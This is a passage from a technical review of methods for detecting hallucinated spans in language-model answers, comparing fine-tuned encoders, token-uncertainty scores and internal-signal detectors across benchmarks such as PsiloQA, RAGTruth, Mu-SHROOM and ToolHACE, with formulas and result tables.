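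Dong and colleagues probably calculated SOPO's 254 ms per answer by dividing the total time by the number of answers. The detector writes an average of 751 tokens per answer, so a single request would have to produce almost 3,000 tokens per second to finish in that time, which is implausibly fast. If they did divide the total, each request would take about eight seconds with 32 running at once. Qwen3.5-2B should be much quicker because it writes only a short list, which is empty if the answer is sound, but Kovács and colleagues published no timings for it.

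The methods differ even more in training compute. LettuceDetect needed one A100 GPU, and Niu and colleagues used four to fine-tune Llama 2 13B. SOPO's reinforcement learning used 20 A800 GPUs for about 16 hours.

An encoder is cheaper to run than a commercial model. Belyi and colleagues report that the encoder Luna cost 97% less than GPT-3.5 and responded 91% faster. The vLLM project estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request.

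### HaluGate and DeepPavlov

vLLM designed HaluGate to check answers before they reach the user, without a GPU. In its example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the generator answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles such a request in three stages:

1. A small ModernBERT classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking. It lets through requests for poems, opinions or help with code. Its accuracy on validation data was 96.4%.
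2. The token detector compares the answer with the tool output and marks "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment model (the sentence-comparison classifier that checks each marked span) labels both spans as contradictions, the most serious category.

The operator chooses whether HaluGate responds to a problem by attaching a warning for other software to act on, inserting a warning into the answer, blocking the answer or only recording the problem. If a question calls for facts but no tool has supplied any, HaluGate can label the answer as unverified.

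The three stages together take a median of 76 ms, compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM reports for generating an answer. Token detection takes longer on longer sources, about 125 ms at 4,000 tokens and 365 ms at 16,000. The entailment model runs once per marked span, so answers with many marked spans also take longer.

The prompt filter skips prompts that need no check. vLLM reports that it improves efficiency by 72.2% when about 35% of prompts can be skipped. This figure seems too high, since skipping 35% of the checks can save at most 35% of the checking time. The filter also leaves code unchecked, although detectors trained only on prose would be of little use there.

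HaluGate's accuracy is harder to judge than its speed because vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete pipeline. The token detector alone had an F1 of 59%. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were wrong. The entailment model can remove some of these false alarms, but it can't catch the hallucinations that the token detector missed because it checks only flagged text.

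Version 1.1 of DeepPavlov, an open-source language-processing library, adds a hallucination detector. Nikolaev and colleagues packaged the mmBERT model that Rykov and colleagues had trained on PsiloQA for use from Python, the command line or a web interface. The detector's average IoU over PsiloQA's 14 languages is 62.3, compared with 48.4 for Qwen2.5-72B with three worked examples in its prompt, the best prompted model they tested. They warn that the detector is not yet suitable for high-stakes use and is especially weak on summaries.

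The library also has a classifier for "evergreen" questions, whose answers rarely change, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. A system can save time by answering these from the generator's memory instead of retrieving documents, but then the hallucination detector has no source to check the answer against.

### Choosing between answers

A detector can also reduce hallucinations by selecting the best of several answers. Niu and colleagues tried this with their fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 450 test prompts, using one pair of weaker generators and one pair of stronger ones. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that contained a hallucination.

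| Way of choosing | Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.4 | 9.8 |
| The answer with fewer marked spans | 41.1 | 5.6 |
| Only an answer with no marked spans | 19.3 | 4.8 |

The strictest rule left the weaker pair without an answer to 122 of the 450 prompts, and the stronger pair without an answer to only two. Generating more candidates would fill some of these gaps, but each one means generating and checking another answer. Almost one in five of the weaker pair's answers in which the detector found no hallucinations still contained one.

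## Trained encoders compared with uncertainty-based methods

On PsiloQA, a fine-tuned encoder locates hallucinations much more accurately than the tested measures of the generator's uncertainty. Averaged over 14 languages, mmBERT has an AP of 75, compared with 52 for Focus, the best of three uncertainty-based methods. But mmBERT had the advantage of being trained on PsiloQA, and its input included the passage that contains the right answer. LettuceDetect-base, which also receives the passage but was trained on RAGTruth, has an AP of only 41.

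### Scores from token probabilities

When a generator writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ a probability. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token it wrote, $x_i$, given the text before it:

$$u_i^{\text{prob}}=-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Entropy uses the whole distribution instead:

$$u_i^{\text{ent}}=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

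Neither score separates doubt about a fact from doubt about how to word it. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) tries to remove the doubt about wording. In the version tested by Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, it takes the ten likeliest tokens for a position and puts each in place of the one the generator wrote. An entailment model then decides whether the new text has the same meaning as the original, contradicts it or does neither. If $E$ is the set of tokens that keep the meaning, including the original, and $C$ the set that contradict it, then

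$$u_i^{\text{CCP}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{v\in E}p(v\mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{v\in E\cup C}p(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

Tokens that do neither drop out of the calculation. Suppose a generator writes "The bridge opened in 1936 and is 503 metres long" and is equally unsure about "1936" and "metres", with these made-up probabilities:

| | "1936" | "metres" |
|---|---|---|
| Token written | 1936 (0.40) | metres (0.40) |
| Same meaning | none | meters (0.30), m (0.15) |
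| Contradiction | 1932 (0.30) | feet (0.15) |
| Neither | May (0.15), the (0.15) | none |
| Negative log-probability | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Entropy | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| CCP | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Probability and entropy don't distinguish the two tokens. CCP gives "1936" a score of $-\ln(0.40/0.70)=0.56$, which is higher than the score for "metres" because most of the alternatives to "metres" are other ways to write it. If the generator had given "1936" a probability of 0.99, all three scores would be close to zero and the wrong year would go undetected.

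### Doubt fades after the first wrong token

Token probabilities also tend to miss the later tokens of a hallucinated span. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, ran RAGTruth's answers through the four open models that had written them to recover the probabilities. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated span from sound tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but none of the scores they tested did much better than chance on later tokens. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens are later ones, which entropy detects poorly.

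The likely reason is that a generator predicts each token from the ones it has already written. If it invents a station called "Harbour Street", its uncertainty may be high at "Harbour" but then low at "Street". Even for first tokens, the result varied greatly from one answer to the next.

Focus deals with this by passing doubt on to later tokens. It scores only keywords, such as names and numbers, and gives every other token a zero. For a keyword,

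$$u_i^{\text{Focus}}=h_i+\gamma\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}\,u_j^{\text{Focus}},\qquad h_i=-\log\hat p(x_i)+2^{\hat H_i}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention to earlier tokens that goes to token $j$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. $\hat p$ is the generator's probability after an adjustment that gives rare words more weight and common words, such as "the", less. $\hat H_i$ is the entropy of the adjusted distribution in bits, and $2^{\hat H_i}$ is roughly the number of options the generator was choosing between.

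A token generated with high confidence has an $h_i$ of about 1. Suppose "Street" is such a token, "Harbour" scores 5, and "Street" places 80% of its attention on "Harbour" and the rest on words that score zero. "Street" then scores about $1+0.9\times0.8\times5=4.6$, nearly as high as "Harbour". Correct words can receive high scores in the same way, and Yeh and colleagues found that Focus sometimes penalizes correct text that follows uncertain text.

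### Sampling several answers

Semantic entropy, a sampling method, groups several answers to the same question by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

In its simplest form, $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. If six of ten answers say that the bridge opened in 1936, three say 1932 and one says 1934, semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten say 1936, the entropy is zero, even though 1936 is the wrong year.

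Grouping whole sampled answers removes uncertainty about wording more thoroughly than CCP does, but it produces only a single score for the answer. Sampling also takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as generating one answer, according to *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What it needs from the generator | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of each token written | Tokens |
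| Entropy | The full distribution at each position | Tokens |
| CCP | The likeliest alternatives and their probabilities | Tokens |
| Focus | The full distribution and the attention weights | Tokens |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | Whole answers |

If the generator is closed, a developer can run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities. The scores then measure how improbable the text is under the substitute model, whose knowledge may differ from the generator's. Many published tests of uncertainty-based methods use such substitutes.

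### The PsiloQA comparison

Rykov and colleagues ran eight detectors on the PsiloQA test set. The table gives their English results and the means over all 14 languages, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | AP, English | IoU, English | Mean AP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.4 | 45.7 | 48.0 | 34.5 |
| CCP | 62.5 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 34.7 |
| Focus | 63.6 | 45.7 | 52.3 | 36.8 |
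| LettuceDetect-base, trained on RAGTruth | 54.2 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| ModernBERT-base, trained on PsiloQA | 81.6 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| mmBERT-base, trained on PsiloQA | 84.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 62.3 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | 62.4 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three examples in the prompt | 63.2 | 40.0 | 64.6 | 38.3 |

CCP and Focus improve on plain token probability by only two and four points of AP on average. Training makes a far larger difference, and mmBERT beats Focus in every language:

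| Language | Focus, AP | LettuceDetect-base, AP | mmBERT, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.9 | 46.2 | 70.7 |
| Basque | 52.8 | 30.8 | 65.3 |
| Catalan | 39.9 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| Chinese | 53.1 | 31.0 | 73.8 |
| Czech | 43.9 | 32.5 | 67.6 |
| English | 63.6 | 54.2 | 84.9 |
| Finnish | 68.9 | 57.4 | 75.9 |
| French | 53.7 | 37.5 | 73.5 |
| German | 32.7 | 32.2 | 61.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 33.2 | 78.3 |
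| Italian | 48.1 | 35.4 | 73.8 |
| Persian | 47.1 | 32.5 | 75.2 |
| Spanish | 61.7 | 51.3 | 84.8 |
| Swedish | 56.2 | 49.0 | 84.0 |

Language models did better than mmBERT in three languages. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher AP in German and Chinese, and FActScore was slightly ahead in Basque.

The IoU scores of the uncertainty-based methods look like an artefact of the threshold. All three methods have the same IoU in English (45.69), and they also tie in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. Their APs differ, so they rank the characters differently, and the identical IoUs are unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that the threshold that worked best on the validation data marked every character as hallucinated. IoU would then equal the average share of hallucinated characters, which in English would be 45.7%.

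If so, LettuceDetect-base is slightly worse at marking spans in English than a detector that marks the whole answer. Because of this high share, a random ranking of the English characters would also have an AP near 50, so LettuceDetect-base's AP is barely above chance and Focus's is further above it.

### Was the comparison fair?

The encoders receive the Wikipedia passage as input, while the uncertainty scores come from generators that answered without it. An encoder can check a date against the passage, but the generator had to produce that date from its training, so some of mmBERT's lead comes from having the passage.

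Reading the passage isn't enough for an encoder to outperform Focus, however. LettuceDetect-base reads it too, but has a lower AP than Focus in every language except Catalan. The main difference between LettuceDetect-base and Rykov and colleagues' ModernBERT-base is the training data, and switching from RAGTruth to PsiloQA raised the AP in English from 54 to 82. Both encoders could read the same passage, so the gain came from learning what PsiloQA's errors and labels look like.

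The encoder has partly learned GPT-4o's way of labelling, which the test labels share. An uncertainty score cannot learn whether the labeller would mark "1936" or "in 1936". A fairer test would use human labels and give both kinds of detector the same evidence. No published experiment does all of this for the same set of detectors, but several do part of it.

PsiloQA should suit uncertainty-based methods in one respect, because its answers are generated from memory. A generator that answers wrongly from memory often lacks the relevant knowledge, so its uncertainty should be high. There is less reason to expect high uncertainty when a generator misreads a document in its prompt.

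### Human labels in Mu-SHROOM and HalluEntity

Humans labeled Mu-SHROOM, so an encoder gains no advantage there from having learned GPT-4o's labeling habits. Rykov and colleagues tested their multilingual mmBERT on it without further training. Its mean IoU over the 14 languages was 0.57, only 0.05 lower than on PsiloQA. In German, its IoU of 0.64 was higher than the best competition entry's 0.62, but in Chinese it reached only 0.38, compared with 0.55 for the best entry.

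Two competition entries handled the lack of a source differently. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) combined fact-checking against Wikipedia with a fine-tuned BERT-based detector for common hallucination patterns, and its system finished in the top ten in eight languages. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) adapted SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples from the generator. The adapted version also draws on external knowledge, because a generator's samples can all share the same error. The team's approach, which included a second method that checks claims against references, averaged an IoU of 0.53.

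That is close to mmBERT's 0.57, so a trained encoder may have only a small advantage over a consistency check that has outside evidence. But a check that uses external knowledge is not purely an uncertainty-based method, and Rykov and colleagues didn't run Focus, CCP or token probability on Mu-SHROOM.

Yeh and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on HalluEntity, their collection of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941", and 15% of these are hallucinated. The labels derive from existing true-or-false judgements of the facts in each biography, which GPT-4o matched to the text and people then corrected. ChatGPT's own probabilities weren't available, so 17 open models read the biographies instead. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best F1:

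| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is close to AP. SAR weights each token's negative log-probability by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning.

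CCP gets its best F1 by marking every unit as hallucinated, and the two simplest scores do hardly better. Focus is clearly ahead, perhaps because it mostly scores names and numbers, which are the words most often wrong in these biographies. Focus also carries uncertainty forward from earlier words to later ones, which helps because errors become more common towards the end of a sentence, rising from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six. The choice of score mattered much more than the size or family of the model that supplied the probabilities.

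Rykov and colleagues also ran mmBERT on HalluEntity. Its AP was 41 after training on RAGTruth's question-answering part, 56 after training on the English part of PsiloQA, and 63 after training on both. Focus scored 40, which suggests that a suitably trained encoder still does better on text from a generator it hasn't been trained on. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Rykov and colleagues count characters, and hallucinated words tend to be longer than correct ones such as "he" and "on", which raises the AP of even a random ranking.

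### Giving the uncertainty method the source

A language model can read the retrieved passages before it scores an answer, which gives an uncertainty-based method the same evidence as the encoder. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested this with four open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their main score is perplexity, which is high when the answer is surprising given the question $q$ and the passages $C$:

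$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid C,q,x_{<i})\right)$$

Each question had an ordinary answer that the passages supported and an answer in which a model had made one unsupported change, such as a new name, date or number. The two groups were matched in length, so length alone barely distinguished them. Perplexity identified the altered answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the model and the question set. The best of three other detectors, one of them LettuceDetect, scored 0.68 to 0.84, and its score was lower than perplexity's in all eight comparisons.

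This setup favours perplexity. The sound answers are what the model wrote when it answered normally, so it assigns them high probability. The altered answers come from a special instruction that is not in the prompt when the model scores them. LettuceDetect was also tested on a kind of data it had not been trained on.

In Ansari and Agrahari's tests on naturally occurring errors, how well perplexity detected unsupported answers depended on the number of retrieved passages in the prompt. With only the top-ranked passage, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.29 for Gemma 3 4B on one question set and 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B on the other. Both are well below 0.5, which means that unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. The model often gave a plausible answer learned in training, with high confidence, although the passage lacked the decisive fact. Both scores rose to about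 0.75 with two passages and about 0.83 with four.

The low figures are based on few supported answers, only seven out of 100 for Qwen. Some of the confident answers may also have been true, since the labels record only whether the passage supports an answer. Perplexity doesn't distinguish answers based on the passage from answers based on what the model learned in training. An encoder trained to compare texts should be less likely to confuse the two.

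On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth's question-answering part, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.58 across four scoring models. Combining it with two other probability scores and a measure of how much the answer differs in meaning from the passages raised this to 0.64. The four models were at a disadvantage because they hadn't written the answers, but LettuceDetect hadn't written them either.

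*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compares LettuceDetect-large with several uncertainty-based methods on the same tests, using Qwen3-4B in place of the generator. The table gives AUROC in percent, and an asterisk means the detector was trained on data from the same collection.

| Detector | Scored by | RAGTruth (QA) | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | token | 95.6* | 61.0 | – | 69.0 |
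| Perplexity | token | 64.6 | 58.4 | – | 59.6 |
| LettuceDetect-large | answer | 91.9* | 65.8 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Semantic entropy | answer | 68.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 55.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | answer | 61.1 | 74.2 | 83.4 | 68.4 |

On RAGTruth, the encoder outscores the uncertainty-based methods by 24 to 31 points. On the other three collections, it leads perplexity and semantic entropy by only three to nine points and scores below SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT needed five extra answers per question and, in this form, cannot show where the error is. In most cases, Ridder and colleagues ran the sampling methods on only about 100 prompts per collection, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better.

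They also ran a test without any passage, using questions about well-known subjects. LettuceDetect-large had an AUROC of 94% to 97% when a passage was present, well above perplexity's 81% to 83%. Without a passage, its AUROC fell to 31%, which is worse than guessing, while perplexity's fell to 62%. An uncertainty score is therefore a possible but weak fallback when retrieval returns nothing.

### Trained detectors that use internal signals

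Detectors differ in whether they learn from labels and in whether their input is the text or the generator's internal state. The comparison so far has mixed up these two differences. Some detectors learn from labelled hallucinations, as an encoder does, but take the vectors inside a language model as input.

Furumai and colleagues compare the vectors that an open model computes for each answer token with and without the source in the prompt. If $h_i^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$ are the two vectors, their detector, CORTEX, uses the difference

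$$\Delta h_i=h_i^{\text{ref}}-h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$$

A token that rests on the source should change when the source is added. A later step in an argument may rest on the source only through earlier parts of the answer, so CORTEX also computes how much of the change comes through those tokens:

$$c_i=\Delta h_i-\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. A small network turns $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$ into a score.

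The last step smooths the scores, assuming that neighbouring tokens have the same label 99.3% of the time. If a three-token answer has scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, smoothing raises the middle score to 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 gives one span instead of two.

On the question-answering part of RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B, the difference vectors alone gave a token-level AP of 0.47. Adding $c_i$ raised it to 0.53, and smoothing raised it further to 0.59. Negative log-probability from the same model, with the same source in the prompt, had an AP of 0.05, which is no better than a random ranking. Access to the source is evidently not enough to make an uncertainty-based method competitive on these answers, and a detector needs labels to extract the information about hallucinations that the model contains.

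Furumai and colleagues didn't test an encoder. CORTEX's AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 is slightly lower than the 0.96 that Ridder and colleagues measured for LettuceDetect-large on the same part of RAGTruth. However, the two experiments count tokens differently, and LettuceDetect had more training data. Smoothing would also work on an encoder's output and might repair its fragmented spans.

Ridder and colleagues compared an encoder with their detector, RAGognizer, a small network attached to a middle layer of a generator. They train the detector and generator together, adding the generator's usual next-token loss to the cross-entropy for the hallucination labels with equal weight. The generator thus learns to separate hallucinated from non-hallucinated tokens in its internal vectors.

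The training data consists of questions about facts whose Wikipedia references date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the generators to have learned them. Half of the prompts include the passage with the answer, and the other half include only similar passages without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinations in the generators' answers.

On these questions, RAGognizer had a token-level AUROC of 93%, compared with 61% for LettuceDetect-large. LettuceDetect led by five points on RAGTruth, which it was trained on, but RAGognizer still reached 90%. Neither detector was trained on HDM-Bench, where RAGognizer led by 77% to 69%. This is the best available evidence that detectors using a model's internal signals transfer better than encoders that classify the text. But RAGognizer's model, Qwen3-4B, is ten times the size of LettuceDetect-large, and the two detectors were trained on different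 data, so the source of the advantage is uncertain.

Joint training also made the generators hallucinate less. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 5.6% to 3.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 57% to 13% for Llama 2 7B, partly because Llama declined to answer twice as often. An encoder can't make the generator hallucinate less, but it can be added to a system without retraining the generator.

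SpanUQ, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, learns to predict uncertainty instead of hallucination. It reads vectors from three of the generator's layers, finds the spans that each make one claim, and estimates how often new answers from the generator would fail to support each claim. In "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", it might give "Polish physicist" a score of 0.08 and the incorrect date "1901" (she won in 1903) a score of 0.81.

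SpanUQ's training labels come from sampling, but once trained, it adds less than 3% to the time of a single pass through the generator. It avoids the two main drawbacks of sampling, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't show where in the text the problem is. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94 for five generators. This measures how well SpanUQ predicts disagreement between samples, so false claims that the generator repeats every time wouldn't lower the score. The score therefore can't be compared with an encoder's score for finding unsupported text.

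### Combining text, entailment and surprisal

A detector can also use uncertainty as one input among several. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes each word of an answer with 33 numbers. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word occurs in the source. Seven come from a DeBERTa model that checks whether the source entails the sentence. The other six come from TinyLlama, a small language model, and measure how surprising the word is. A recurrent network processes the words in both directions and turns these numbers into a score for each word.

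On RAGTruth, TinyLlama's entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.55, and the best single feature, a drop in entailment, had 0.64. The recurrent network reached 0.84 with all 33 features. In a single run, it scored 0.832 with only the text features and 0.845 with all of them, so the uncertainty and entailment features together added only 0.013.

The order of the words was more useful. A model that classified each word separately reached 0.77, and the recurrent network reached only 0.79 when the words were shuffled. In RAGTruth, a word is hallucinated 90% of the time if the previous word was, but only 0.6% of the time if it wasn't, so a detector gains a lot from using the neighbouring words.

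Itkin argues that existing detectors lose this information because they score tokens in isolation. That applies to raw probabilities but not really to an encoder, whose vector for each token depends on the rest of the answer. LettuceDetect-large has a span F1 of 0.59 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.39 for Itkin's detector. Itkin attributes the difference partly to size, since the detector's recurrent network has about 3,000 times fewer parameters than LettuceDetect-large. But the detector also has to run DeBERTa and TinyLlama, which together have more than three times as many parameters as LettuceDetect-large.

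Adding a trained detector that uses a model's internal state helped more than adding surprisal, a plain measure of the model's uncertainty. On answers from RAGTruth's open generators, Itkin's features had an AUROC of 0.82, and features measuring Qwen3-14B's attention to the source had 0.84. Together, they reached 0.87. Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar gain from combining LettuceDetect-large with a classifier trained on a language model's vectors.

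## Performance on new domains, languages and generators

Fine-tuned encoders usually lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. The loss can be small or almost total, depending on what has changed. For example, in answers based on tool output, LettuceDetect-large marks invented offers almost as well as an encoder trained for the task, but it rarely marks wrong values correctly.

### Five kinds of change

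Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, because the benchmark determines which errors occur and what counts as finding them. A detector that scores well on one benchmark may do badly after any of these changes:

- The kind of source changes, for example from Wikipedia passages to the output of a database.
- The type of error changes. A detector that has mostly learned to find added details may overlook altered numbers.
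- The share of hallucinated text changes. This affects how many warnings are false alarms, even if the detector ranks tokens as well as before.
- The language changes, and with it the amount of pretraining text behind the encoder and the way its tokenizer splits words.
- The generator changes. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and those may be harder to recognize.

Several of these changes usually happen at once. A company that replaces its generator, for instance, also changes the types of error and how common they are. Few experiments vary one factor and hold the others fixed, so it is often unclear which change caused a drop in performance.

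### From prose to tool output

Ivanov and colleagues compared detectors trained on five datasets by testing each on ToolHACE's 11,606 test answers. One of the datasets, HAD, covers 12 text-generation tasks and 11 categories of error. A detected span counted as correct only if its IoU with an annotated span was at least 0.75, so marking "in 1936" instead of "1936" (an IoU of 0.57) would have been an error. The table gives span F1 for the three error classes that have spans. The ModernBERT-large trained on RAGTruth is LettuceDetect-large.

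| Detector | Training data | Answer mismatch | Overgeneration | Missing tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 64.7 |
| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| ModernBERT-large | Glaive | 30.6 | 24.8 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | HAD | 6.9 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | PsiloQA | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
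| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Glaive | 57.2 | 30.6 | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | HAD | 31.3 | 27.9 | 43.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | PsiloQA | 41.2 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | none (prompted) | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 65.8 |

Training the encoder on ToolHACE itself raised its average score by at least 20 points over training on any other dataset, but the gap varied widely by error type. On missing-tool errors, LettuceDetect-large came within about four points of the in-domain encoder, although its training data, RAGTruth, contains no tools. An offer to book a restaurant without a tool for it is also unsupported text, which is common in RAGTruth. On answer mismatches, LettuceDetect-large fell almost 50 points behind. RAGTruth's business records are structured data too, so an unfamiliar format can't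 be the only reason. It probably matters more that RAGTruth has far fewer contradictions than baseless additions.

Glaive, the collection of tool-use dialogues with inserted errors, was by contrast the best outside source of training data by far for helping Qwen3.5-2B detect mismatches, but one of the worst for overgeneration. The best training data therefore depends on which errors the developer most needs to catch.

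PsiloQA was the worst training source for the encoder, which flagged nearly every correct answer. Its response-level F1 for the three error classes was 31, 47 and 37, almost exactly what a detector that flags everything would score. PsiloQA's high share of faulty answers is one possible cause, but this is only an inference, and encoders trained on Glaive, which has an even higher share, did not flag everything. Qwen3.5-2B trained on PsiloQA did not flag everything either, and its F1 for recognizing correct answers was 64, compared with 5 for the encoder. That is still poor, because a detector that never flags anything would score between 62 and 68. The encoder may do worse partly because it flags an answer after marking a single token, whereas a generative detector has to write out a span.

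Span length may partly explain the encoder's span F1 of 4.9. Most PsiloQA spans have fewer than five words, while overgeneration and missing-tool spans in ToolHACE are often whole sentences, and marking only a few words of a sentence fails the 0.75 test. False alarms on correct answers can't explain the score, because Ivanov and colleagues computed span scores only on answers with errors.

Without any training for the task, GPT-4o located errors as well as the in-domain encoder. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 did about as well, scoring 65.5 and 67.8. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the three models' scores by only −2.0 to +0.3 points. On whole answers, however, the in-domain encoder had an average F1 of 93.6, compared with 65.0 for GPT-4o. Part of that gap may come from clues in the inserted errors that only a detector trained on ToolHACE could have learned.

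Ivanov and colleagues also trained uncertainty heads, small networks that estimate a language model's uncertainty from its internal signals, using Llama 3.2 1B as the language model. The heads trained on ToolHACE reached a span F1 of 31 to 35 and a response-level F1 of 88 to 91. These heads recognized faulty answers nearly as well as the encoder did but were much worse at finding where the errors started and ended.

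### Where PsiloQA transfers well

Rykov and colleagues found the opposite ranking of RAGTruth and PsiloQA. They fine-tuned mmBERT on RAGTruth's question-answering part, on the English part of PsiloQA, or on both, and tested each version on three other English collections. One was FAVA-Bench, which has 902 texts annotated with the six FAVA error types. Each table cell gives IoU followed by AP.

| Test data | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
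|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 40.3 / 46.5 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 55.9 / 67.3 |
| HalluEntity | 28.1 / 40.9 | 30.8 / 56.3 | 25.5 / 63.4 |
| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 / 18.6 | 14.3 / 23.1 | 14.9 / 17.4 |

On Mu-SHROOM, the version trained on PsiloQA did slightly better than a typical human annotator, whose IoU is about 56. PsiloQA therefore produced a good encoder for factual questions, even though it produced a poor one for tool output. Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that training data without tools transfers poorly applies to tool-based answers, not to PsiloQA in general.

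Mu-SHROOM is hardly a new domain for this detector, though. PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM both consist of answers to factual questions, and Rykov and colleagues used the same generators as Mu-SHROOM. The main difference is that GPT-4o labelled PsiloQA, while people labelled Mu-SHROOM. The result is therefore good evidence that a detector can learn human span boundaries from GPT-4o's labels, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar material. English PsiloQA also has more than four times as many training answers as the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain PsiloQA's advantage.

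FAVA-Bench differs more from the training sets, and no choice of training data helped much. FAVA's error types include subjective statements, a category that neither training set has. A low share of hallucinated text would also lower both scores, so they don't show how far the detector is from useful accuracy.

### From prompted errors to natural ones

Detectors that do very well on deliberately written errors can be mediocre on errors that occur naturally, even after training on natural errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* shows this with Mistral 7B, a decoder, fine-tuned separately on three datasets to classify whole answers. The table compares its F1 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted but not fine-tuned.

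| Test data | Errors | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | prompted | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

TRIVIA+ is the benchmark's own dataset, with 3,224 human-labelled examples drawn from web search results, Wikipedia, medical documents and other sources. Fine-tuning gave a lead of 17 points on HaluEval, five on RAGTruth and none on TRIVIA+. In a plot of an encoder's vectors, HaluEval's prompted errors form a separate cluster, while natural hallucinations mix with answers without hallucinations. A detector that scores near-perfectly on prompted errors may only be recognizing how they were written.

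These results are all in-domain, since each version of Mistral was trained and tested on the same dataset. The paper recommends training on one dataset and testing on another as future work.

### Adding languages to the training data

Training mmBERT on all 14 languages together instead of one at a time raised its average IoU on PsiloQA's test set from 54.8 to 62.3 and raised AP in every language. Joint training also improved results on Mu-SHROOM's human-labelled answers. The table gives the IoU of Rykov and colleagues' models on Mu-SHROOM.

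| Language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 47.2 | 65.9 | +18.7 |
| Basque | 38.1 | 48.2 | +10.1 |
| Catalan | 52.4 | 65.1 | +12.7 |
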